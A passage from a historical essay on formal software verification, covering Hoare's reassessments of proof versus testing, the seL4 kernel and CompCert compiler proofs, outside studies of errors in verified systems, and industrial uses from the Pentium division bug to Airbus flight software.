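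However, Brady and colleagues showed that k/t is the best that testers can expect. To get a program that runs for 10,000 hours between failures, they must test it for about 10,000 hours or more. The software that controls a nuclear plant needs to be that reliable, but a word processor doesn't need to be nearly as reliable. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* gives a similar calculation. To claim with 99 percent confidence that a program fails on no more than one input in 1,000, a tester needs about 5,000 tests without a failure. For one input in a million, the tester needs about five million.

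Rare errors can also be expensive. Hoare pointed to errors that occur only when parts of a system running at the same time interfere with each other because of unlucky timing. Such errors can escape testing for years and then cause a failure that costs many millions, so he advised formal methods researchers to concentrate on them. Cook mentions the Mars Climate Orbiter, a $300 million probe lost to a single bug, but argues that another billion dollars of verification might not have saved it and could have paid for three more missions. The billion is only an illustration, but the owner of a system should ask whether proof would reduce the expected loss more than other uses of the same money.

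### Over-engineering and restarts

Civil engineers calculate the heaviest load a beam might carry, then make the beam at least twice as strong. Hoare saw programmers doing something similar as computers became cheaper. They chose simple algorithms over clever ones, reserved more storage than any record could need, and banned features such as pointers that often cause errors. They also checked for cases that another part of the program should already have ruled out. Hoare thought this might partly explain why less than 20 percent of the code in a large system runs in normal use, and he took that figure to suggest a safety factor of five. The comparison is loose, because most of the spare code in a program does nothing to support the rest.

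Programmers also wrote programs to tolerate failures in other parts of the system. A program that sent a message would wait only a limited time for the reply, and a program that received an implausible message would ignore it. Some systems ran "software audits", which searched their tables for suspicious entries and reset them to safe values. Hoare reported that audits had raised the average time between crashes of an embedded system from hours to months. If these measures failed, the system could restart from a recent valid state, sometimes so quickly that only its log showed the interruption.

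Audits and restarts undermine the collapse argument more directly than anything else on Hoare's list. Dijkstra's calculation gives the probability that every component is correct, but a system that recovers quickly can be useful even if many are incorrect. A telephone exchange can lose a call and few people will mind, but Hoare noted that air traffic control cannot lose data so casually. Restarting also fails if the same input causes the same error again, and a backup that runs the same program, like Ariane 5's, fails along with the original. Extra code adds errors of its own, and Hoare admitted that nobody knew how much over-engineering reduced reliability.

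### What theory contributed

Hoare thought the main effect of the research had been indirect, through the way people wrote programs, and he did not conclude that it had been wasted.

One example was structured programming, which uses loops and conditional statements instead of jumps from one place in the program to another. Programmers had been proud of their skill with jumps, and managers at IBM needed to know that banning jumps would do no harm. A theorem by Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini reassured them. Any program with jumps can be divided into numbered stretches of code and rewritten as a single loop that looks up the number of the next stretch, runs it, and records which stretch comes after it. The new program does the same job without jumps. Nobody would want to write programs this way, but managers could now tell programmers that a solution without jumps always existed. Hoare's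 proof rules also explained why structured programs were easier to understand, since reasoning about jumps takes a more complicated technique.

Hoare's second example was data types. When a programmer declares that a variable holds a whole number, the compiler can reject a program that tries to store a name there. By 1996 programmers relied on these narrow, automatic checks in very large systems that changed constantly. A commenter on an essay by the computer scientist John Regehr (2012) revisiting Hoare's paper objected that most type checkers of 1996 were unsound, meaning that they accepted some programs that could still misuse their data.

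Theory also encouraged information hiding, in which one part of a program cannot see the inner workings of another. The language Algol 60 hid the variables inside a block of code, and later languages extended this to whole modules. Regehr would put modularity at the top of his own list, and he thought it odd that Hoare had not made more of it. Some critical software had grown at least a hundredfold since 1996, but the total size of a well-divided system hardly matters to most people working on it.

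This is a good case for the weakest meaning of "transform", in which formal methods change how people program. But that claim is different from the one about proof, and Hoare did not measure how much these ideas had improved reliability. His evidence came largely from talking to programmers and managers at companies such as IBM and Digital. They had adopted reviews, tests, better languages and redundant checks over the same years, so we cannot tell from their experience which helped most. A decade later, the National Research Council still found very little information on how dependable software was or whether it was improving.

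### Hoare's second look in 2009

In *Retrospective*, written for the fortieth anniversary of his 1969 paper, Hoare (2009) recalled the expectations that had led him to leave industry for a university in 1968. He had thought the subject would occupy him for his whole career, and that industry would not use the results widely until after he retired. He retired in 1999 and judged that he had been right about both.

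This is a recollection from four decades later. The 1969 paper says only that widespread use of proof would have to wait for much more powerful techniques. If he had published the forecast in 1968, it would rank among the field's best forecasts with a date attached, though it was also a safe one, because only early success could have refuted it.

Hoare had expected testing to become less effective as programs grew, and he now said that he had got this "spectacularly wrong". He had not realised that tests "test the programmer, not the program". He wrote that rigorous testing persuaded error-prone programmers like himself to leave the profession. It also gave those who stayed a count of failures to show managers who wanted to deliver too early. He said his basic mistake had been to set proof against testing when engineers needed both.

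After retiring he joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, where he was surprised to learn that the company's programmers used assertions for testing rather than proof. The computer checked the assertions during overnight tests. In the division program, for example, it could check that x = q·y + r on every pass through the loop. If somebody had mistyped the last line as q := 2 + q, dividing 17 by 5 would fail this check after the first pass, when q·y + r is 22. An ordinary test would only reveal a wrong answer at the end. Programmers removed the slower checks before the product went to customers.

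Hoare also explained why accidents had not persuaded managers to try verification. After a failure like Ariane 5's, a manager's first response was to test more, which was reasonable because running the faulty code under the right conditions would have exposed the error. If victims went to court, the company could reply that it had followed the best current practice. Hoare decided that trying to frighten people had been a mistake and that the prospect of lower costs would be more persuasive.

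As evidence of those costs, he cited an American government report that software errors cost the world economy tens of billions of dollars a year. He probably meant the study described in CBS News' *Software Bugs Can Be Lethal*, which estimated the cost at $59.5 billion a year for the United States alone and found that users bore more than half of it. This weakens the commercial argument for proof, because the software company would pay for it while much of the saving went to customers. Hoare had made a related point in 1996, that error rates fall dramatically once the people who make the errors have to pay for them.

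### Attackers look for the rare errors

The software industry eventually became interested in verification for a reason Hoare called "totally unpredicted and unpredictable". Hackers were exploiting errors that no reasonable testing would find, and they occasionally shut down commercial activity around the world, at an estimated cost of $4 billion each time.

Hoare's 1996 explanation assumed that rare errors do little harm, which does not hold when someone attacks the software. These errors are rare because ordinary users seldom supply the inputs that trigger them. An attacker who discovers one of these inputs can supply it at will, so an error that would occur by chance once in 5,000 years may occur several times in an afternoon.

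Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* illustrates the attacker's advantage. Suppose a large operating system has a million bugs, each of which turns up once in a billion hours of testing, so testers find one bug every 1,000 hours. Paddy, who wants to break into an army computer, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, who defends the computer, has ten million hours of testing a year and finds 10,000. That is only 1 percent of the bugs, so there is a 99 percent chance that he has missed Paddy's. (Anderson wrote that Brian finds 100,000 bugs, or 10 percent, which would take 100 million hours, but his conclusion holds either way.) By 2026, AI tools were finding vulnerabilities in large numbers, which makes Paddy's search easier still.

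Real testing is less random than this, and Anderson considered several ways the defender might do better. If only 1 percent of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs about 100 helpers, which is still far less effort than Brian's. A change that removed a whole class of bugs might help more. If half the dangerous errors let an attacker write past the end of a storage area, a new compiler might eliminate them all. Defenders can also make the part of the system that enforces security small enough to check thoroughly, as the Orange Book had recommended. Anderson doubted that this would happen soon, because it would make applications harder to write and drive away developers, whom a software company needs to attract.

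Hoare exaggerated when he called the hacker unpredicted. Anderson notes that security specialists had known since at least the early 1970s that finding and patching holes was not enough, and the Orange Book had already been an attempt to create demand for verified security among governments protecting secrets. But Hoare and others had not foreseen that millions of ordinary computers on a shared network would make security a commercial problem. The Code Red worm alone did an estimated $2.75 billion of damage, and in 2005 viruses reached radiotherapy machines in Merseyside and Boston.

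Microsoft responded to the new demand partly with static analysis, a kind of formal method. The company had spent many millions of dollars and about three years on a Common Criteria evaluation of Windows 2000, yet people kept finding serious vulnerabilities in it. For the next server version, Microsoft analysed likely attacks in advance and ran static analysis tools on the code. According to the National Research Council, that version, Windows Server 2003, had about half as many critical vulnerabilities in use, even before it was evaluated. The comparison comes partly from a Microsoft employee on the council's committee. It also does not show how much the tools contributed, because Microsoft made several changes at once.

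Regehr reported in 2012 that lightweight tools like these were widely used but that mainstream programmers had not adopted correctness proofs at all. Companies were still releasing software and patching it afterwards. He knew of no better alternative than full formal verification of security properties, though he expected some of those properties to be very difficult even to state.

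## 1999–2020: the verifying-compiler challenge and the first large verified systems

Hoare had worked out why software did well without proof, but he did not give up on proof. After moving to Microsoft in 1999, he revived one of the field's oldest ambitions, a compiler that checks whether a program is correct before anyone runs it. His paper *The Verifying Compiler* proposed this in January 2003 as a "grand challenge" for computer scientists around the world.

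### A challenge with a test of success

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. Hoare's proposed verifying compiler would also try to prove that a program satisfied the types and assertions written in it. King's 1969 verifier was the first attempt, and Hoare listed the idea among past challenges as "abandoned in 1970s". He thought a grand challenge might take a thousand person-years of research over ten years or more, and that it needed a clear measure of success.

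By Hoare's measure of success, the verifying compiler would become a standard part of a widely used programming toolset. People would have used it to check millions of lines of open-source software for properties such as structural integrity and security, and to verify the critical parts more thoroughly. This work would have removed thousands of errors. Hoare also looked forward to a day when ordinary commercial software would have an 80 percent chance of needing no corrections in its first ten years, but he gave no date for that.

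Several of Hoare's reasons for optimism concerned resources. Computers had more capacity, SAT solvers were getting much better, and open-source programs with millions of users justified almost any effort to improve them. He also wrote that model checkers could now discover the relevant invariants, the part of his own method that requires ingenuity. The risks he saw came mostly from existing code. Many of the errors the compiler found might be too rare to be worth correcting, and many failed proofs would be due to an unstated precondition rather than a real error.

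Hoare compared his challenge with others and classed a program that plays Go at a professional standard as "too difficult". A Go program beat a professional player in 2015, when the verifying compiler was still years from being a standard tool. Hoare was wrong about which problem was ready to be solved, though few people in 2003 would have disagreed with him about Go.

### The Verified Software Initiative

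In *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research*, Hoare (2005) hoped that researchers could meet the challenge fifty years after King proposed it. "We only have fifteen years left to do it," he wrote.

That July he and Jayadev Misra of the University of Texas at Austin proposed a public repository of hundreds of programs, each used in real life and checked by a program verifier (*Verified software*, Hoare and Misra 2005). The programs would range from a thousand to a hundred thousand lines of code and total more than a million. Hoare and Misra expected the work to take over a thousand person-years, in three phases of about five years each, starting perhaps in 2010.

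Hoare and Misra also ranked the properties to be proved, from the absence of specific errors such as buffer overflows up to total functional correctness. Code verified at any level would count towards the million lines if researchers plainly stated the assumptions and limits of each claim. Stating them avoided the common confusion over what "verified" means, and accepting any level made the target easier to reach.

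Hoare, Misra and colleagues (2007), in *The Verified Software Initiative*, turned the proposal into a manifesto, which *ACM Computing Surveys* published in October 2009. It promised three things within fifteen years:

1. a comprehensive theory of programming that covers the features people need to build practical and reliable programs;
2. a coherent set of tools that automates the theory and can analyse software of industrial strength;
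3. a collection of realistic verified programs that could replace unverified ones already in service and stay verified as they changed.

The manifesto draft doesn't mention the million lines, but Shankar, one of its four signatories, gives that figure as the goal in his slides, *The Verified Software Initiative*.

Hoare and colleagues expected a shortage of trained researchers to be the project's main obstacle in its early years. The project also needed continuous funding, which usually required a policy decision that the agencies had not made. Industry had to contribute realistic programs and turn the prototype tools into products. Universities rewarded quick conference papers more than work on tools. The main scientific risk was that programs might vary too much for experience with one to help with the next. Hoare and colleagues wrote that the project "may well fail", but that the incremental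 improvements alone would more than justify its cost.

The various documents imply different deadlines, all of which have now passed.

| Document | Horizon | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hoare's 2003 article | Ten years or more | 2013 at the earliest |
| Hoare's 2005 paper | Fifty years after King's thesis | 2019 or 2020 |
| Hoare and Misra's proposal | Within twenty years | 2025 |
| The manifesto | Fifteen years | 2022 from the draft, 2024 from publication |

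In 2009, the year the manifesto appeared in print, two research groups published accounts of the kind of program it called for.

### seL4

The kernel of an operating system has unlimited access to the hardware, so an error in it can undermine everything else on the machine. A microkernel is kept as small as possible, and the rest of the operating system, including device drivers, runs as ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described a microkernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and a machine-checked proof that the C code follows its specification. They believed it was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles had attempted to verify a kernel in the 1970s and finished about 20 percent of its proofs in five person-years.

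The seL4 team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification describes what each operation does. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures the kernel uses to do it. The team first wrote this level as a working prototype in the programming language Haskell and translated it automatically into the proof assistant Isabelle. The lowest level is the C code, which programmers rewrote by hand for speed.

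The scheduler, which decides which thread (a running program or part of one) gets the processor next, shows how the levels fit together. The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any ready thread or a special idle thread that does nothing. In the executable specification, the scheduler searches a list of queues from highest to lowest priority and takes the first ready thread. The C code does the same with pointers and arrays. If a high-priority thread A and a low-priority thread B are both ready, the abstract specification allows A, B or the idle thread, while the other two levels allow only A.

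The lower description refines the higher one if the higher one allows everything the lower one can do. To prove this, the team defined a relation between the states of the two systems, for example between a set of ready threads and the queues that store them. They showed that whenever the lower system takes a step from a related state, the higher one can take a matching step that leaves the two states related. Since this holds for every step, it holds for runs of any length. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification.

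The choice of specification matters here as much as it did for the division program. A scheduler that always picked the idle thread would never run a program, yet it would satisfy the abstract specification. Proving that the kernel meets that specification therefore does not show that it shares out the processor sensibly. The second proof rules out such a scheduler, because the executable specification fixes the order of the search.

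The proof covers every possible behaviour of the programs that run on the kernel, including malicious ones. If the team's assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or subvert it with a buffer overflow. In 2009 these assumptions included the correctness of the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the handling of the processor's caches. The team had not verified the 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, and the proof applied only to single-processor machines. The blog microkerneldude reports that a later proof connected the C code to the executable machine code, so the team no longer had to assume the compiler was correct.

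### What seL4 cost

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle text, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of C. At 220 working days a year, the work averaged half a day per line of C. About nine of those person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Counting only the 11 person-years specific to seL4, the team verified between three and four lines of C per person per day.

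Specialists working on secure systems around 1980 had managed two to six lines a day. The comparison is unfair to the seL4 team, who were proving more about harder code, but proof clearly still took a lot of work after thirty years of better tools. The design, prototype and C code together took only 2.2 person-years, much less than the proof.

Klein and colleagues predicted that building a similar kernel again would take eight person-years, six of them for proof. That would be twice the effort a standard estimating tool gave for an ordinary kernel of this size. Later evidence is encouraging but indirect. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) lists two person-years for mC2, a 6,500-line kernel that a different team verified with a different method.

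Students using the kernel and programmers adapting it to another processor had found 16 defects in the C code, and verification found another 144. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification, but a large number could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. Checking the design had earlier led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of which corrected errors.

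The team also recorded the work needed to repair the proof after a change, which De Millo and colleagues had expected to be prohibitive. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. Small optimisations took similarly little work. But a new way of replying to messages, which affected less than 5 percent of the code, took about a year because it broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on. The work depended on how many invariants a change disturbed, and the number of lines changed was a poor guide to it.

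The kernel remained fast, whereas the Los Angeles team's simplifications for verification in the 1970s had made its kernel ten times slower. A message between programs took 224 processor cycles, against 206 for a comparable kernel that used hand-written assembly code, though the newer kernel's developers had not yet verified the fast version of this operation when they published the figure. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) describes later work on extending the method to larger systems by estimating proof effort in advance and generating code together with its proof.

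### CompCert

The seL4 proof of 2009 still relied on an ordinary C compiler being correct. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* described CompCert, which translates a large subset of C into instructions for the PowerPC processor, then popular in aircraft. Its developers wrote most of it in Coq and proved it correct there. The first proof about a compiler, published in 1967, dealt only with arithmetic expressions, and it took about forty years to get from there to a compiler that industry might use.

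CompCert's *Context and motivations* states the main theorem in words. If the compiler translates a source program without reporting an error, the observable behaviour of the compiled code is one of the possible behaviours of the source program. Observable behaviour means the program's inputs and outputs and whether it stops, runs for ever or goes wrong. A source program can have several possible behaviours because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which to evaluate an expression's parts.

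The theorem gives no guarantee for programs that go wrong, meaning those that do something C leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. This is partly because a good compiler removes calculations whose results are never used. If it removes a division by zero, the compiled program will continue where the source program would have failed.

If a program never goes wrong, its compiled code satisfies any specification of observable behaviour that the source satisfies. Suppose somebody writes the division program in C and proves that it prints the right quotient and remainder whenever y is positive. If CompCert accepts the program, the PowerPC code also prints them, without any proof about PowerPC instructions. If y is 0, the source program loops for ever, and so does the compiled code.

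CompCert compiles a program in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. Each pass has its own proof, and if every pass preserves the program's behaviour, so does the whole chain. For some of the harder optimisations, the developers left the pass unverified and instead verified a much simpler checker, which compares the pass's output with its input and rejects the result if it cannot confirm that they match. Proof assistants similarly rely on a small kernel to check proofs.

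Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem but be useless. The developers rely on testing to find out whether CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile. The theorem also doesn't guarantee how fast the compiled code runs, because running time is not part of the observable behaviour. In 2009 the proof began after the compiler had parsed and simplified the C text and ended before it printed the assembly code, so it did not cover the parser, assembler or linker.

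### Outsiders look for errors

Both teams had an interest in the success of their own systems, so tests by outsiders are better evidence. Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, and reported the results in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Each program ends by printing a number computed from its variables. The testers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers printed. If one compiler's number differed from the majority's, that compiler was probably at fault.

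The method works only if each program has exactly one correct result. The C standard of 1999 lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 cases where the compiler may choose, and most of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code serve to avoid them. Csmith revealed, for example, that a version of the GCC compiler shipped with the Ubuntu operating system made a function evaluate 1 as greater than 255.

The group reported more than 325 errors, and every compiler it tested, including CompCert, both crashed and silently produced wrong code on valid programs. CompCert's errors were all in parts that nobody had proved. The tests, which one of Lipton's readers had reminded him of, found no errors in its middle section, where optimisation happens and where all the other compilers had errors. This is the best controlled comparison in the record, because the same tool tested proved and unproved compilers that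 did the same job. It slightly favours CompCert, which performed fewer optimisations than GCC and so had fewer opportunities to go wrong.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, did the same for three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers cooperate by exchanging messages and must give consistent answers even when messages go missing or machines fail. The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and files, and found 16 errors.

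| Where the error lay | Number |
|---|---|
| The layer connecting verified code to the network and disk | 11 |
| The verification tools | 3 |
| The specification | 2 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

One of the errors in the connecting layer shows how a correct proof can fail to protect users. Chapar stores data on several computers and is meant to guarantee that no client sees an effect without being able to see its cause. Client A stores "NA" under one key and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads the request and stores "Reply" under a second key. The network then delivers a second copy of A's first message, and the server applies it again, which changes "Request" back to "NA". Client C can now see the reply but not the request. The algorithm assumes a reliable network, but the developers had connected it to one that can lose or duplicate messages.

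Verdi's connecting layer relied on one network read returning a client's whole message, so the server crashed when it received only part. Verdi also failed to separate commands properly, so a client could hide a second command in a key's name. Errors in the verification tools could be more worrying, because two of the errors in IronFleet's tools could make them report an incorrect program as verified.

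Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for errors in the protocols. They found none, which is impressive because their review of known errors in mature, unverified distributed systems turned up many at that level. The 16 errors they did find were in the specification, the tools and the connecting code, which typically came to only a few hundred lines. They built a testing kit for those parts that could detect 13 of the 16 errors.

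Three systems and 16 errors are too few for the exact proportions to mean much, but they agree with the results for CompCert. Verified code had very few errors of the kind the proofs covered, and most of the remaining errors came from wrong assumptions about what surrounded it. Verification therefore made tests more useful, because testers knew where to look. The seL4 project still runs tests on its kernel, partly to exercise code whose behaviour the proof assumes.

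### "Hacker-proof" helicopters

The boldest public claims concerned seL4. In 2012 the American military's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to build vehicles that attackers could not take over remotely. Its researchers worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A red team of professional attackers tested the vehicles before and after this work.

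The red team took control of the original quadcopter. The researchers then wrote new flight software in a restricted language that rules out memory errors, and used seL4 to keep the parts of the system apart. The red team then had six weeks and the complete source code but could not find a way in. On the Little Bird helicopter, the attackers started with full control of a Linux system on the mission computer and tried to reach the flight controls from there. They could crash Linux but could not get out of it.

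*New Scientist* called the kernel "unhackable" in 2015, and *Quanta Magazine* headlined its September 2016 report on the Little Bird trial "Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed". Researchers had given journalists some encouragement. Klein and colleagues opened their 2009 paper by calling complete verification "the only known way to guarantee that a system is free of programming errors". Huang and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately never call a verified system bug-free, since, they write, that would also require proving the specification correct and complete.

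The proofs were narrower than the headlines. Researchers had proved that the kernel follows its specification and keeps programs apart according to the permissions that the system's designers set. If the designers had mistakenly allowed the camera software to send commands to the flight computer, the kernel would have delivered them. The Linux system had no security proof and was evidently insecure. The restricted language kept memory errors out of the flight software but did not guarantee that the helicopter would fly correctly. The proofs did not rule out attacks that jammed the radio, used a stolen password or tampered with the hardware.

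The proofs also did not cover information leaks through timing. In January 2018 researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that exploit the way processors run instructions before knowing whether they are needed or allowed. The attacks can expose secret data through small differences in how long operations take. Following its specification exactly does not protect a kernel from them if the specification does not mention time.

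The trial was demanding. The attackers knew the code and started with access that a real enemy would first have to gain, and their success against the original quadcopter showed that they were competent. But only one team took part, its time was limited, and it tested only attacks on software. The result supports the claim that an attacker who controls one part of such a system will find it very hard to reach the others. Most computers lack this property, which is valuable in a helicopter.

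### The initiative at its deadlines

The million-line target is the easiest part of the challenge to check. Huang and colleagues list 32 deployed verified systems, and the sizes in their table add up to about 2.6 million lines. Nearly a million of those lines are in Quark, a web browser in which a small verified kernel confines a large amount of unverified code. The lines counted for the compilers CompCert and CakeML are mostly proof. Excluding these three systems leaves about 1.4 million lines.

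The total probably exceeds a million lines of verified code, though much of it carries only modest guarantees. Two aviation systems written in SPARK account for 600,000 of those lines. One, for the C-130J military transport, dates from the 1990s. Hoare and Misra had planned to include code from earlier critical projects, so it is fair to count the C-130J code. But they wanted a shared repository on which everybody could try new tools, and proprietary aviation software does not provide that.

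The range of verified programs came closer to the manifesto's goals. It had called for an embedded operating system, a compiler, a desktop application and part of a web service, among others. By 2020 researchers had verified the seL4 operating-system kernel, the CompCert compiler, the kernel of the Quark browser, and the confidentiality of CoCon, a conference-management system. The manifesto also called for verified programs to replace unverified ones in service. Microsoft Research began Project Everest in 2016, aiming to do this for the software behind secure web connections (Project Everest, 2025), and some verified cryptographic code now runs in ordinary browsers.

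By 2009 Hoare could list logics for pointers, objects and communicating processes that had not existed when he wrote his original rules. Researchers later verified multiprocessor kernels, a task the seL4 team had put off. But each group tended to use its own logic, and nobody produced the unified theory that Hoare and Misra had described.

Researchers did not produce the coherent toolset. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 11 of the 32 systems depended on Coq, 10 depended on the solver Z3, and the rest used various other tools. A proof in one proof assistant is generally of little use in another. Sharing worked best at the lowest level, where different verifiers can pass their verification conditions to the same solver.

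The verifying compiler had not become a standard tool by 2020, or by 2025. Compilers for the most popular languages check types, and some check more, but they do not try to prove a programmer's assertions. Commercial software still needs frequent corrections, so Hoare's hope of ten years without any is far from being met. He and Misra expected that getting programmers to use the results would remain a "considerable task" after their project, so slow adoption alone does not prove them wrong.

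It is harder to say how much the unmet conditions were to blame. Agencies paid for workshops and many separate projects, but they never funded the initiative as one long international programme, like those for telescopes and particle accelerators. Huang and colleagues record roughly 400 person-years of effort, of which 250 went into verifying the protection software of one nuclear power station, Sizewell B in England, before the initiative began. Their figure excludes the work of building the tools, so the total effort may have approached the thousand person-years that Hoare and Misra requested. Even so, the money came without the coordination they had thought essential, which may explain why the collection of programs did better than the common toolset.

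One of Hoare's technical arguments also failed, and more funding might not have changed that. He was right that computers and solvers would keep getting faster. In 2009 he multiplied the gains since 1969 and got a trillion-fold improvement, equivalent to a thousandfold increase in each of memory, speed, affordability and the efficiency of proof algorithms. But he also expected machines to find the invariants. In the first and larger of seL4's two proofs, people had to think of them, and establishing them took 80 percent of the effort.

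## 1994–2026: where formal methods came into routine use

The verifying compiler that Hoare proposed in 2003 never became a standard tool, but some engineers were already using formal methods daily by then. Chip makers were among the first to use them routinely, because they can't patch a faulty circuit the way programmers patch software.

### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed that his new Pentium computer gave a different result from his older ones for a sum of reciprocals of prime numbers. He traced the fault to the chip's division instruction and told colleagues about it at the end of October. In the best-known example, the Pentium divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and gave 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382.

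The Pentium divided numbers using a version of long division in base 4. At each step it multiplied the remainder by 4, looked up the next digit of the quotient in a table, and subtracted that digit times the divisor. The digits ran from −2 to 2, so a later step could correct an earlier one that had subtracted slightly too much or too little. But all the later steps together can correct an error of at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + …, or two thirds, of the divisor. The method's invariant is therefore that the remainder never exceeds two thirds of the divisor in size.

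If the divisor is 3, for example, the remainder must stay between −2 and 2. Multiplying a remainder of 2 by 4 gives 8. The table should then supply the digit 2, which leaves 8 − 2·3 = 2, within the limit. Five entries at this edge of the Pentium's table held 0 instead of 2. The digit 0 leaves the remainder at 8, which later digits cannot correct. Proving that every table entry preserves the invariant is the same kind of argument as the proof for Hoare's division program, and it would have exposed the five entries.

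Intel estimated that about one random division in nine billion would go wrong and that a typical spreadsheet user would meet the error once in 27,000 years. This was Hoare's argument for leaving rare errors alone. Customers rejected it, partly because anyone could now type in an example like Nicely's and watch the chip fail. IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip. In December Intel offered to replace any faulty Pentium, and it set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

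### Proof at the chip makers

Intel's competitor AMD reacted quickly. In 1995 Moore, who had co-written the theorem prover that figured in the Orange Book debates, worked with two colleagues on a machine-checked proof that the division routine of AMD's K5 processor rounded correctly.

Intel built tools that combined model checking with theorem proving and used them on its products for more than a decade afterward. One of their main techniques was symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit on variables instead of numbers. If a simple adder receives the bits a and b, its output is the formula "exactly one of a and b is 1". The tool compares this formula with the specification, so a single run covers every input. Dijkstra's 27-bit multiplier would need 54 variables instead of 2^54 tests. The formulas for multiplication grow too large to handle at once, so engineers split the circuit into pieces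 and use a theorem prover to combine the results.

For the Core i7, Intel applied this technique to the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out every basic operation. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (2009) reports that formal verification had until then mostly supplemented testing, but that the team "dropped coverage driven testing entirely" for the cluster. Arithmetic suited this approach best, and the paper notes that engineers had already verified the arithmetic circuits of a series of designs. McCarthy's forecast that proof would replace debugging therefore came true in one part of one kind of product, where an international standard defines the correct result of every floating-point division.

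Formal tools that need no specialist spread fastest across the chip industry. Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software and surveys the industry every two years, reported that use of automatic formal tools rose by 62 percent between 2012 and 2014, while use of property checking, for which engineers write their own specifications, grew only slowly. The automatic tools extract properties from the design and check, for example, whether the circuit can ever reach a certain state.

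That surge did not last. A later post from Siemens reported that since 2012 use had grown 6 percent a year for automatic tools and 4.2 percent a year for property checking. Growth of 6 percent a year adds up to 60 to 80 percent over eight to ten years, so most of the rise came in the first two years. At 4.2 percent a year, the use of property checking takes about 17 years to double, though engineers use it much more on designs with over ten million logic gates.

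Formal tools have not made chips reliably right the first time. In 2024 only 14 percent of projects produced a chip that worked without a second version, the lowest share in two decades, according to Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024). A chip can need a second version because of problems that a proof of its logic does not cover, such as timing or power consumption. Designs had also become much more complex.

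### Trains and aircraft

Paris opened Line 14, a driverless metro line, in October 1998. Its developers wrote the safety-critical software with the B method, which the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial had created. Engineers using B refine an abstract specification down to code, as the seL4 team later did. The project produced about 86,000 lines of Ada and 27,800 proof obligations, and the tools proved more than 90 percent of the obligations automatically. The developers skipped unit testing of the proved software and reported no errors in it during later testing or the first years of service.

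Railway signalling suits this approach because its main safety rules, such as never allowing two trains on the same stretch of track, change little from one line to the next. Abrial thought other industries would be slow to follow. In a statement for *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, by Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), he described railways as "fervent adopters" but wrote that aerospace companies "firmly resist", often because managers do not want to disrupt methods that took a lot of effort to put in place. He expected this resistance to last another thirty years.

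He judged aerospace by a strict definition of formal methods, which includes only proof. Airbus had been using automatic analysis for years. In 2003 a French tool called Astrée proved that the main flight control program of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, could not cause run-time errors such as the failed conversion that destroyed Ariane 5. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary computer.

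Astrée uses abstract interpretation, which replaces exact values with approximations that are easier to calculate. The simplest approximation is a range. If a speed lies between 0 and 300, the analyser can calculate that ten times the speed lies between 0 and 3,000 and fits into a 16-bit integer. Ranges can also cause false alarms. If x lies between 0 and 10, then x − x is always 0, but a tool that tracks only ranges calculates that it lies between −10 and 10. If the program uses x − x + 5 as a divisor, the tool warns of a division by zero that cannot happen. Astrée's designers added approximations suited to flight control software until the false alarms on the A340 program disappeared.

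In 2011 the aviation standards body RTCA published DO-333, a supplement to its rules for airborne software. It lets manufacturers replace some required tests with formal analysis if they justify the assumptions behind it, but they must still test on the real hardware. Companies can therefore choose proof where it is cheaper than testing, whereas the British defence standard of 1991 required proof regardless of cost. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A380.

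Proof has also made some aircraft software faster. The formally verified compiler CompCert allowed Airbus to cut the worst-case execution time of some of its programs by 12 percent, according to *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza et al., 2025). A flight control program must meet its deadlines even in the worst case, so its worst-case execution time limits how much work a given computer can do.

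The developers of iFACTS, which predicts aircraft paths and warns Britain's air traffic controllers of conflicts, specified its functions in Z and wrote 150,000 lines of SPARK. They proved that the program has no run-time errors, but Bowen reports that they did not consider a proof against the full specification cost-effective. Their judgment is strong evidence about where proof stops being worth its cost, because airlines, regulators and passengers all depend on the software and its developers were among the world's most experienced users of formal methods.

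### Drivers and phone apps

Around 2000, faulty drivers caused most Windows crashes. Drivers are programs that operate devices such as printers. Other companies wrote most of them, but users blamed Microsoft for the crashes. Microsoft's researchers built a tool, later released as the Static Driver Verifier, that checks whether a driver follows the operating system's rules. One rule is that a driver must never acquire a lock it already holds, because doing so would freeze the computer.

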